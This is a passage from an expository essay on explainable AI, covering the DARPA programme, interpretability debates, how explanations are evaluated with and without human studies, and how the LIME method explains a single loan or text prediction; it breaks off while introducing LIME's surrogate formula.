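# Explainable AI, Users' Mental Models and Accountability

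## What explainable AI is meant to achieve

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research on how to show people why a machine-learning system gave a particular output. Its supporters expect explanations to give users an accurate understanding of a system and to make the people who run it answer for what it does. The field became prominent through a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The programme's managers, Gunning and Aha, define explainable systems in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* as ones that can give a human user their rationale, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future.

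### A bank's model and one applicant

Suppose a bank wants a computer to sort loan applications into two classes, "refuse" and "grant". It has records of thousands of past applications, each with the loan officer's decision and facts such as the applicant's income, the size of the loan, any unpaid debts and the time spent at the current address. Engineers call these input facts features. A learning algorithm uses the records to adjust a large set of internal numbers until the outputs match the officers' decisions as closely as it can. The result is a trained classifier, a procedure that uses a new case's features to assign it to a class. Its output, the prediction, is often a probability, and the bank picks the cut-off above which it refuses a loan.

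A woman applies with an unpaid debt and a recent house move on her record. The model gives her a refusal probability of 0.9, and the bank turns her down.

She can learn almost nothing from the 0.9 about why the number is so high. The debt might account for nearly all of it. The house move might too, which would bother most people, since moving house is not much of a reason to deny someone credit. It's also possible that the two together raised the number when neither would have done so alone.

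The bank will have tested the model before using it. The usual test is to hold back some of the files, train the model on the rest, and count how often it is right about the ones held back. If the bank holds back 2,000 files and the model matches the officer's decision on 1,700 of them, its held-out test accuracy is 85%. This figure describes the model's record over many cases, whereas the 0.9 is its output for one woman. The test catches a model that has merely memorised its training files, but it misses many other faults. Accuracy here means agreement with past loan officers, so if the officers were prejudiced, a model will score well by copying their prejudice.

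A model can also score well by relying on irrelevant features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that distinguished online messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% held-out accuracy. One prediction they examined relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so relying on these words did not lower the test score.

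### Black boxes and readable models

A model is a black box when people can observe its inputs and outputs but its inner workings are hidden from them or too complex to follow. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) summarises an analysis by the computer scientist Ed Felten, who separates confidentiality (a bank keeps its model secret) from complexity (nobody could understand the model even if the bank disclosed it). He also identifies two other problems. A model may make unreasonable decisions, and people may understand how it works but still want to know how its decisions are consistent with law or morality. Mueller and colleagues think explanation methods might help with complexity. It is hard to see how these methods would help with confidentiality.

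Most recent AI is built on neural networks, which are normally complex. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a Brussels centre on regulation, points out that a neural network consists of huge quantities of weights, and that the raw numbers mean nothing to a reader, even in very basic examples. The bank's engineers could print out every weight and still not be able to tell the applicant why she got 0.9.

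Some models are simple enough to read. A decision tree is a series of if-then questions, such as whether an applicant has an unpaid debt and, if so, whether her income is above a certain level. The applicant could trace the path that led to her decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms that a human understands. A small decision tree clearly has this quality. A model that adds up weighted features also looks readable, but as Ribeiro and colleagues note, nobody can take in the reasons for a prediction if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it. Interpretability also depends on the reader, since a specialist may follow a diagram that baffles a customer.

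When people cannot interpret a model directly, a separate procedure can produce a post-hoc explanation after training. The procedure leaves the model unchanged and gives people something simpler to examine, such as a short list of the features that most influenced the model's output.

The usual argument against always using readable models is that they are less accurate. Gunning and Aha describe an inherent tension in which the best-performing methods are often the hardest to explain. They illustrate it with a graph that they call notional, so the graph is not evidence that the tension exists. CERRE accepts that there is a trade-off but expects it to shrink as methods improve. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects explaining black boxes after the fact and argues that people should build interpretable models instead.

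Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why this applicant got 0.9. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, including which features usually matter and where it tends to go wrong. CERRE compares the documentation that a global explanation relies on to the leaflet in a box of medicine, which lists the active ingredient, doses and side effects but contains nothing about any particular patient. Neither kind can replace the other, because income might be the most important feature across all the bank's customers and still have played almost no part in this woman's refusal.

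### Who wants an explanation, and what for

CERRE sorts the audience for explanations into four groups, and all four turn up at the bank.

Developers want to know whether the model works as intended, what causes its errors and how to fix them. They are experts and can usually take their time. The decision-maker, here a loan officer with the 0.9 on her screen, has to decide only whether to go along with it in this case, and may have just a few minutes. The applicant, who is the person affected, wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly, whether she can contest the refusal and perhaps what she could change to get a different answer next time. An auditor, regulator or judge normally gets involved afterwards and asks whether the system performs properly and whether a particular decision was lawful.

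An explanation that suits one audience may be useless to another. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formality regulators and auditors need can conflict with the simplicity end-users want. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, describe one attempt to meet these different needs. An IBM demonstration set at a lender has separate screens for the bank customer, the loan officer and the data scientist, each more complex than the last.

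The same researchers also found that the categories overlap. They interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, and nearly all had held more than one role. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they got. More often they asked what data had gone into the system, or wanted to see it handle unusual cases, or wanted a developer to sit with. This suggests that not everyone wants an on-screen explanation. But the interviewees were mid-career and senior people with postgraduate degrees, and most of them could telephone an engineer. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of what people without that access need, such as a refused loan applicant.

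### From expert systems to the DARPA programme

People wanted computers to explain their conclusions well before machine learning became dominant. MYCIN, a program of the 1970s, advised doctors on drugs for serious infections, using if-then rules that its designers had drawn from medical experts. A doctor could ask how it had reached a conclusion or why it was asking for a certain fact, and it would display the rules it was using. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reasoned in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Physicians seem to have agreed. Mueller and colleagues cite a ranking of 15 abilities that such a system might have, in which explaining its decisions came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth.

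The explanations were still disappointing. One of MYCIN's rules held that an infection in someone who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may be fungal. The program could cite the rule but contained no information about why living there should matter. Critics in the 1980s concluded that reading out a program's steps is not the same as explaining its answer. Expert systems then fell from favour, and explanation research declined too, entering what Mueller and colleagues call an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s.

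Neural networks renewed interest in explanation and made it harder. MYCIN's rules were fairly easy to turn back into English because they had begun as things that experts said, but a network's weights did not start out as sentences. Mueller and colleagues warn that newer systems may struggle to produce even the kind of explanation that researchers in the 1980s had already found inadequate.

Three pieces of work shaped the revival. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, a post-hoc method that explains a single prediction of any classifier by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around that case. A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers were judging interpretability by the standard "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed ways to test it properly. In May 2017 DARPA's four-year programme began. Eleven of its teams built explainable systems. A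 twelfth team, based at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and including the psychologist Robert Hoffman, studied how explanations affect the people who receive them. Hoffman's group developed ways to measure users' mental models, meaning their understanding of what an AI system does, how it works and where it fails.

The programme ended in 2021. One of its eleven teams (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and that these are often hard to break. Doubts have grown since. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with some fifty signatories, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should give up on post-hoc explanations as a way to win users' trust and have qualified experts verify what systems do. Their criticism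 does not cover models that are readable from the start.

### The argument in five claims

The case for explainable AI is really a chain of claims, and different people have supplied different links.

1. *Nobody can fully specify some tasks, so test scores cannot settle whether a system is acceptable.* This is Doshi-Velez and Kim's starting point. A bank may want a "fair" classifier, but fairness is too abstract to write completely into a program, and the model may have a bias that nobody thought to test for. They do not say this of every system. A machine that sorts letters by postal code can do without explanations.

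2. *An explanation can describe the model truly.* If the bank tells the applicant that her debt produced most of the 0.9, then the debt has to have done so in the model, and not merely in a plausible story about it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and they aim for one that holds in the neighbourhood of a single case. Afroogh and colleagues make an objection out of this: if a simple stand-in matched the original perfectly, the original would not be a black box at all. That is true as far as it goes, but an approximation can still be good enough for a purpose, provided somebody has checked how far off it is.

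3. *People who receive the explanation understand the model better.* *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), from Hoffman's group, describes a user who starts with a rough mental model and refines it through experience and explanations. A true explanation can fail at this point simply because the loan officer misreads it. She may also feel that she understands when she doesn't.

4. *Better understanding leads to better reliance.* The loan officer should follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. More trust is not the aim, since an officer who trusts the model more will also follow it into more of its mistakes. CERRE cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept bad recommendations.

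5. *Better understanding also lets someone hold the system's owner to account.* Once the applicant knows that the refusal turned on an unpaid debt, she can show that she paid it, or that it belongs to someone with the same name. She still needs somebody who can make the bank answer her.

People who believe an inaccurate explanation are worse off than if they had received none. A loan applicant might spend a year clearing a debt when she was actually rejected because she had moved house. Explanations can also help people hold a bank accountable without improving its everyday decisions. A loan officer might make no better decisions with explanations than without them, while an auditor with a month to study the same explanations could use them to show that the bank has been penalising people for moving house.

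## The case for a science of interpretability

The first of the five claims, that test scores cannot show whether some systems are acceptable, comes from a short 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim. The paper presents an argument, without experiments, about when people need explanations and how researchers could find out whether an explanation is good. A lot of later criticism of the field repeats some part of this argument.

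The argument starts from the premise that people want machine-learning systems to be safe, treat people fairly and protect privacy, as well as make accurate predictions. Accuracy is easy to measure, but these other qualities often aren't. Nobody can list every test that a partly self-driving car would have to pass, or every factor that might make a credit-scoring system discriminate. So people rely on explanations instead. If a system can explain its reasoning, they can check whether that reasoning is safe or fair. But researchers do not agree on what makes a system interpretable or how to measure interpretability, so nobody knows how well this approach works. The field therefore needs definitions and experiments.

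The step about checking is the weakest because it assumes that explanations are true and that people understand them. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer no evidence for either assumption, though they claim only that explanation is one way among others to make hidden problems visible.

### Knowing it when you see it

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability leaves open what counts as understanding. They admit that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", and they want experiments to fill the gap.

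At the time, researchers mostly took one of two approaches. Some showed that their system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable somehow (Doshi-Velez and Kim cite the LIME paper as one example). Others declared a whole class of models interpretable, such as lists of rules or linear models that use few features, and then looked for the best model in that class. Both groups relied on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it" to judge whether people could understand the result. Doshi-Velez and Kim agree that people are the right judges of what people can understand, but object that this standard gives no way to compare. Researchers can't use it to determine whether a list of fifty rules is as interpretable as a list of five, or whether a model that uses three facts about a loan applicant is easier to follow than one that compares her with three typical past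 customers. Nor can they determine whether an answer that holds for loan officers also holds for surgeons.

The word "interpretability" may not refer to a single property. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature of the time and found that authors used the word for several different properties. Some meant that a person could work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. Some meant that each part of the model had an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Others meant that mathematicians understood the training procedure and could prove that it would settle on a single solution. Post-hoc explanations differ from all of these because they may tell a user something useful without showing how the model works.

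A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. The common view that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not is right about the training procedure. But a linear model can have too many features for anyone to work through, and to match a neural network's accuracy it often needs features that engineers have processed so heavily that they mean little to a reader. The weights can also mislead. Lipton points out that a model might link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu depending on whether it also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

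Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense. The definition that Doshi-Velez and Kim gave a year later is open to this criticism because it covers all the senses without specifying one. They address this by asking what people can do with an explanation in a particular task and using the results to define the term. This works well enough for research, but it means that a buyer or regulator learns almost nothing from the word "interpretable" when no task or audience is given.

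### Incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim think that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that people haven't fully specified a problem and no available measure captures everything that matters. They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, which people can quantify. For example, several instruments may give different positions for a missile, but engineers can calculate the likely size of the error.

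The bank's loan model has both problems. Its 85% accuracy comes from a sample of 2,000 files. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000), or about 0.008, so the true figure very probably lies between 83.4% and 86.6%. Testing 8,000 files would halve the margin. But more files won't reveal a prejudice against people who move house a lot, because the extra files contain the same prejudice and the formula has no term for it.

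The paper gives five situations in which such gaps arise. A scientist may want knowledge from a model, but nobody can write a complete formula for knowledge. The designers of a complex machine can't list every way it might fail. Fairness raises the same problem as in the bank example, and some biases are discovered only afterwards. For instance, the numerical codes that language software uses for words absorbed gender stereotypes from text without anyone intending it. A system may also optimize a stand-in for the real goal, such as controlling cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Finally, two goals may conflict, such as privacy and accurate prediction, and somebody has to decide case by case how much of one to give up for the other.

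The last of these fits less well than the rest. If both goals are well defined, the unknown is how they trade off, and a graph of one against the other would probably help more than an account of the model's reasoning.

Lipton also traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what a model learns to optimise and what people care about. He retells an example from Caruana and colleagues, who described a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of dying and assigned a lower risk to those who also had asthma. The pattern was accurate, since asthmatics in the records died less often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatics would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. Finding this pattern improves a model's score on held-out records, but a doctor who reads that asthma lowers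 the risk will object at once.

An obvious reply is that people should try to close the gap so that they won't need explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede much of this. They note that researchers on fairness and privacy have turned some of their criteria into formal definitions, and that their fields then flourished without interpretability. Suppose a regulator decides that men and women who are equally likely to repay must have the same chance of a loan. An auditor can check that by counting, without knowing how the model reached any decision.

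So people need explanations in fewer cases as they get better at stating what they want. Some need will probably remain, because people can only use a count to answer a question they have thought to ask. The regulator's rule, for example, covers men and women but not people who move house. This is also why fairness appears on both sides of the argument. Even though fairness can be defined precisely, someone still has to decide which definition to use and which groups to compare.

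### When a good record is enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that some systems don't need explanations, such as ad servers, machines that sort post by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance systems. In their view, a system can do without explanations if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system thoroughly enough in real use, to trust it even though it isn't perfect.

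Aircraft collision avoidance is the hardest of the three examples to justify. A mistake may kill hundreds of people, so these systems can't be excused from explanation on the ground that mistakes don't matter. They may also seem to be an example of incompleteness, because two aircraft can approach each other in endlessly many ways and nobody could test them all. The case for excusing them therefore depends on how well they have performed in use. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite these systems elsewhere in the paper as an example of technology that users trust, but they give no evidence of how well the systems perform.

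They also write that all three kinds of system compute their output without human intervention. That is true of the computing, but on an airliner a pilot normally receives the instruction to climb or descend and has to carry it out. This doesn't hurt their case much, because a pilot with a few seconds to react has no use for a list of reasons. The pilot needs to know beforehand that following the instruction is safer than ignoring it, and that knowledge comes from testing and training.

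Now suppose engineers replace the old logic with a neural network. The task and the stakes are the same, but the years of validated use belong to the old system. Until the new one has its own record, people have good reason to ask how it works. They would have similar reason to ask if the old system stayed but the traffic changed, for example because large numbers of drones began to share the airspace. A system earns the exemption through its record under certain conditions, so nobody can grant it to collision avoidance in general.

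Some critics would extend this exemption far, especially in medicine. London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. He thinks the demand for explanation may rest on a mistaken picture of medical expertise, which is less orderly and harder to explain than people suppose. If doctors may use a drug because it reliably works, it seems inconsistent to forbid them an accurate model because nobody can explain it.

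One reply is that a diagnosis helps a patient only through what doctors and patients do with it, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors can follow might produce better results than a more accurate one that they ignore or misuse. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly treats opacity as a problem insofar as it stops people from ensuring that a model will work on new cases or from making good decisions with it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, adds that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. This is an empirical claim that could be false in many settings.

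The other reply is that a model can have a good record and still be dangerous. The pneumonia model would have looked excellent on past cases. A proper trial, in which doctors used it to decide who got urgent care, might well have exposed the problem with asthma, but only after some asthmatics had gone without treatment. An explanation could have exposed the problem before anyone was harmed.

The two sides are closer than they sound. London's argument is a generous reading of the second exemption that Doshi-Velez and Kim allow, and the dispute is over how many systems qualify for it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, takes a position between the two. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

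### Three ways to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to test the explanations that people do need, and they sort the possible tests by how closely each one resembles real use.

*Application-grounded evaluation* involves real users and the real task. At the bank, working loan officers would decide files with and without explanations, and researchers would count how many of the model's mistakes they caught. The paper's examples include doctors making diagnoses and homework hints that researchers judge by how well students do in a later test. It recommends comparing the machine's explanations with ones written by humans, which is a demanding baseline. If experts are hard to get, researchers can use a shorter or partial version of the task. These studies are slow, expensive and hard to design well, but they give the strongest evidence because they test the system on the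 task it is meant for. They suit researchers who claim to have helped with a specific application. The results may not carry over to other applications, so success with loan officers is weak evidence that explanations would help radiologists.

*Human-grounded evaluation* also tests explanations with people, but gives them a simpler task, usually one that members of the public can do. Researchers can recruit far more participants this way, and pay them less than they would pay doctors. It suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best when they are short of time. But the simpler task may leave out what makes the real one difficult. For example, a student sorting invented loan files doesn't have to meet targets or deal with angry customers, as a loan officer might.

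Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three experiments of this kind.

In a *binary forced choice*, people see two explanations and pick the one they think is better. For the applicant's refusal, one might be a list of three features and the other a paragraph of text. This is the easiest experiment to run and probably the least informative. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), which used an assistant that teaches chess concepts, argues that most explanations make users more satisfied whatever their quality or correctness. If so, people may choose an explanation that is wrong.

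In *forward simulation*, people get an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. If the bank's model wrongly refuses a reliable borrower, the correct answer is "refuse". If answers were scored against the right lending decision instead, people who know a lot about lending could score well without having learned anything about the model.

In *counterfactual simulation*, people see an explanation, an input and the output, and say what would have to change for the output to be different. The refused applicant also wants to know this. She may wonder whether the model would have granted the loan if she had paid off the debt, or whether it would still have refused her because of the house move.

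The last two experiments measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output for a given input, or say what change would alter the output. (Lipton uses the word more strictly, for models simple enough to work through by hand.) Because both tasks have right and wrong answers, it is harder for an explanation to score well just by being appealing.

*Functionally-grounded evaluation* scores explanations without testing them on people. Researchers choose a formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features in a list, and a computer calculates it. This costs little and needs no ethical approval, and once the proxy is fixed, improving the score is an ordinary optimisation problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim think the method is most appropriate when researchers have already validated that kind of model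 in experiments with people. If earlier studies had shown that people can follow trees up to four levels deep, a researcher could present a more accurate four-level tree without testing anyone again. They also accept it when a method is still immature, or when experiments on people would be unethical.

Their general rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. Someone who says that explanations help loan officers has to test loan officers, or at least people doing a closely related task. Someone who says only that a new algorithm finds shorter rule lists may just measure the lists, provided there is evidence that shorter lists are easier to understand. The rule is easy to break without noticing, because evaluations that don't test people depend on earlier studies that did.

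### A table of tasks and methods

The science of interpretability would never get far if every explanation method needed a new expert study for each use. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a way to reduce the number of studies. They imagine a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell holds a score for how well people did that task with that method. For example, one cell might record how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors to identify pneumonia patients under the age of 30.

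Twenty tasks and twenty methods would make 400 cells, and each of them is an experiment. The hope is that the scores follow a simpler pattern, so that researchers can fill in some cells and predict the rest. The technique they have in mind, matrix factorisation, also predicts which films a customer will like from the ratings of other customers. It describes each task and each method by a short list of numbers and estimates the score for task *i* with method *j* as

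score(*i*, *j*) ≈ *u*ᵢ₁*v*ⱼ₁ + *u*ᵢ₂*v*ⱼ₂ + … + *u*ᵢₖ*v*ⱼₖ

Each of the *k* terms stands for one hidden factor. The number *u* measures how much the task depends on that factor, and *v* measures how well the method provides it. Suppose one factor turned out to be speed. A loan officer's three-minute decision would have a high *u*, and an auditor's month-long investigation would have a low one. A method that lists three features would have a high *v*. With two factors, twenty tasks and twenty methods can be described with 80 numbers instead of 400.

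The calculation doesn't name the factors, so people have to guess what each one means and then check the guess. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer a list of guesses to start with. Some concern the task, such as whether the user wants to understand one decision or the model in general, how much time the user has and how much the user already knows. Someone preventing a medical error at the bedside and someone spotting abusive posts on social media must both judge a single case quickly, so the same kind of explanation might suit both, even though the subjects have little in common. Experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller one that doesn't, which a designer might not expect.

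Another factor is where the incompleteness lies and how severe it is. One person may just be curious about how self-driving cars make decisions, while another wants to check a specific list of situations in which the car would leave the road by ten centimetres. Someone who wants to know whether the car generally drives safely in cities falls between the two, and presumably needs something different from either.

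The remaining guesses concern the explanation. Its basic units, which the paper calls "cognitive chunks", may be raw facts such as an applicant's income, broader notions such as "financially stretched", or typical past cases. It is unclear how many chunks people can handle and whether the number depends on the kind of chunk. A typical case contains much more information than a single feature, so three cases may be harder to take in than three features. It may also help to build chunks out of smaller ones, or to combine them in simple ways, such as a rule that more debt always raises the risk. It is also unclear how well people handle explanations that include probabilities.

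All of these are hypotheses, and cheap experiments with simplified tasks could test them one at a time. The table itself is a more ambitious project, which would need shared collections of real problems and experts available to try out new methods. One suggested collection is a set of loan cases in which the system has to help a lawyer decide whether there was discrimination. Nine years later, *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) still lists shared benchmarks for measuring progress in explanation as one of the field's open problems.

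### Whether researchers followed the advice

Three years after the paper, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), two researchers at Facebook, made much the same complaint in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that the field relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and that many of its claims were too vague for any experiment to refute. They suggested that researchers should be more suspicious of a picture the more it impresses them.

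They show how to repair a vague claim, using neurons that respond strongly to one particular feature, such as curves in an image. The claim that such neurons are "the foundation" of how a network functions can't be wrong, because nobody has defined "foundation". A slightly better claim is that if these neurons matter, researchers should be able to find some. That could be false, but finding a few would prove very little. A better claim still is that switching them off will make the network less accurate. The strongest version is that switching off a curve neuron will reduce accuracy mainly on images with curves, and will reduce it more the more selective the neuron is. This version also includes a rival theory, that the network spreads its information about curves over many neurons, and a prediction of what researchers would see if that theory were true.

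A neuron can track a property of a text without the network relying heavily on that neuron to identify the property. One well-known study found a single neuron in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers switched the neuron off, the network could still label sentiment almost as well as before.

Leavitt and Morcos also criticise researchers for promising explanations that help people and then running no controlled experiments with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to measure how common this is. They worked for three months with a professional librarian on a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning", excluded reviews, workshop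 papers and anything not in English, and found 18,254 papers.

A second search narrowed these down to 253 papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase like "human experiment", "user feedback" or "end-user evaluation". Three people scored each paper 1 if its authors had tested their explanations on humans and 0 if they hadn't. Comparing results with labels that humans had provided, or declaring the method explainable by design, did not count as testing. Sixteen papers were off topic, 109 scored 0 and 128 scored 1. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

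The true figure is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The team read only the 253 papers that matched the second search and in effect counted the other 18,001 as having no human evaluation. The search phrases covered experiments, tests, trials, evaluations, validations, feedback and interviews, but they didn't include "user study", which is probably the most common name for this kind of research. The team would therefore have counted a paper as having no human evaluation if its abstract reported "a user study with forty doctors" and used none of the other phrases.

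Another count from the same year suggests that Suh and colleagues missed many papers with user studies. In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. The two collections may not overlap much, so nobody can simply combine the numbers. But if all 607 papers had been among Suh and colleagues' 18,254, the share would have been at least 3.3%. Suh and colleagues anticipate this sort of objection and reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%.

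Their denominator is also rather broad. It includes any paper with the right words in its abstract, and some of those papers make no claim about what users understand. For instance, a physicist may use an interpretable model to discover a law that other physicists can check directly.

Moshkovitz and colleagues took a narrower sample of papers, from leading conferences. They had a language model answer questions about each paper, including whether its authors claimed to have run a user study.

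| Count | Papers | How the papers were scored | Share with human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a general database | Keyword filter, then human readers | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine-learning conferences | Language model | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 79 from a computer-vision conference, 2025 | Language model | 19% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 108 from a language-processing conference, 2025 | Language model | 20% |

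These figures have weaknesses too. The team compared the language model's answers with their own on only 25 questions, and the two agreed on 22. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Still, Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from top AI conferences, which found human evaluation in about one in five. Between a tenth and a fifth seems a reasonable estimate for leading AI conferences. That is well above 0.7%, but it still means that most such papers include no test of their explanations on people.

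Many of the studies are poor. Of the 128 papers that passed, 13 don't report how many people took part. Some studies had two or three experts as participants, and many used college students in place of pilots or doctors. Researchers sometimes just asked people whether they found the system explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and one with obvious mistakes. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of their 607 papers lacked a baseline or a placebo, which looks like an explanation but contains nothing useful. If Shymanski and colleagues are right that almost any explanation pleases users, a good satisfaction score without a placebo for comparison is weak evidence that the explanation is better than an empty one.

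Suh and colleagues compare this to a company selling a drug it has never tried on patients. The comparison is in tension with the argument about aspirin. Doctors could prescribe aspirin without an explanation because they could see that it worked, whereas researchers in explainable AI often provide explanations without testing them.

A low share of human studies doesn't by itself show that researchers broke the rule about matching evaluation to claim. Doshi-Velez and Kim didn't ask every researcher to recruit participants, and a purely technical paper can be sound if it uses a proxy that others have validated. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of the 617 papers they examined test how faithfully an explanation matches the model. That is sensible, but few people have checked whether a better score on such a test means better understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer,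 Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on this question, which found that a better score means better understanding only up to a point.

The field also has not settled on which proxies to check. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on a 2025 seminar where Timo Speith described a review of 160 publications. The review found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI, many of which overlapped or had several names.

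One defence of the field is that practice has always come before theory in machine learning. Engineers built neural networks that performed well long before anyone had a theory of why, and explanation methods might mature the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that the engineers could at least see their error rates fall. In the sample, 77% of the papers introduce new explanation methods, but researchers have no comparable measure of whether the latest method is better than the last.

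People who use these methods seem to like them anyway. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, and about three-quarters said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. But 44% of respondents said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good.

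## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a post-hoc method by Ribeiro and colleagues, could give the loan applicant a short list of the facts that produced the model's output of 0.9. "Model-agnostic" means the method needs only a model's inputs and outputs. The software makes altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results. People then read this formula, called a surrogate model, instead of the original model.

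Many researchers have used or modified LIME. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited it by January 2025 and catalogued nearly fifty variants.

### Turning a case into parts that are present or absent

LIME first rewrites the case as a list of parts, each marked present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues call this list the interpretable representation. It can be quite different from what the model works with. A text classifier may convert every word into hundreds of numbers, but LIME's list only records whether each word is in the text. For a photograph, the parts are patches of similar neighbouring pixels (superpixels), and the list records whether each patch is visible or greyed out.

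The symbol *x* stands for the original case in the model's input format, and *x*′ stands for the same case as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each part. If the list of parts covers only those the case contains, *x*′ is all ones.

The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". Greying out patches won't reveal that the model relies on the tint, because the tint is in every patch.

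Tables are harder to handle than words because a value such as income can't simply be deleted. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Explaining the Explainer* that, by default, LIME divides the values in each column of the training data into four equal groups. It counts a fact as "present" if the altered applicant falls into the same group as the real one. So if a woman's income is in the second-lowest quarter and LIME reports that it counted against her, this means that being in that quarter did so, compared with a mixture of the other three. A bank that told her "your income was too low" would be claiming something that LIME hadn't found.

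### Running the model on altered copies

Next, LIME makes the altered copies, known as perturbed samples. It chooses at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones. Each copy has a string of ones and zeros, *z*′, and a full version, *z*, that the model can take as input. LIME runs the model *f* on *z* and records the output *f*(*z*), which for a classifier is the probability of the class being explained.

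Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses the example of a spam filter for YouTube comments. The filter gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 0.99 probability of being spam. Of the five altered copies that Molnar lists, the two that keep "channel!" still score 0.99 and the three that lack it score 0.17, so LIME puts all the weight on that word. Molnar also tries a harmless comment, "PSY is a good guy". Deleting words from it doesn't change the filter's result, so every word gets a weight of zero. These weights describe the filter reasonably well, but they don't explain why the comment passed.

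LIME needs many altered copies of an input to explain one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 per explanation in their simulations. With 5,000 copies, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a model with 1,000 decision trees, but explaining how Google's Inception neural network classified a picture took about ten minutes.

For tabular data, the LIME software alters each column without regard to the others, so it may generate an applicant who is 19 years old and has lived at the same address for 30 years. The model's prediction for this impossible person then affects the real applicant's explanation.

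### Weighting the copies and fitting the formula

A copy that differs from the original in one respect is more relevant to it than a copy that differs in ten. LIME therefore gives each copy a weight, which it calculates with a proximity kernel:

πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

*D*(*x*, *z*) is the distance between the original case and the copy, and σ is the kernel's width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The original has distance 0 and so a weight of 1, while very distant copies have weights close to 0.

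The surrogate *g* is usually a linear formula, which starts from a fixed number and adds a certain amount for each part that is present:

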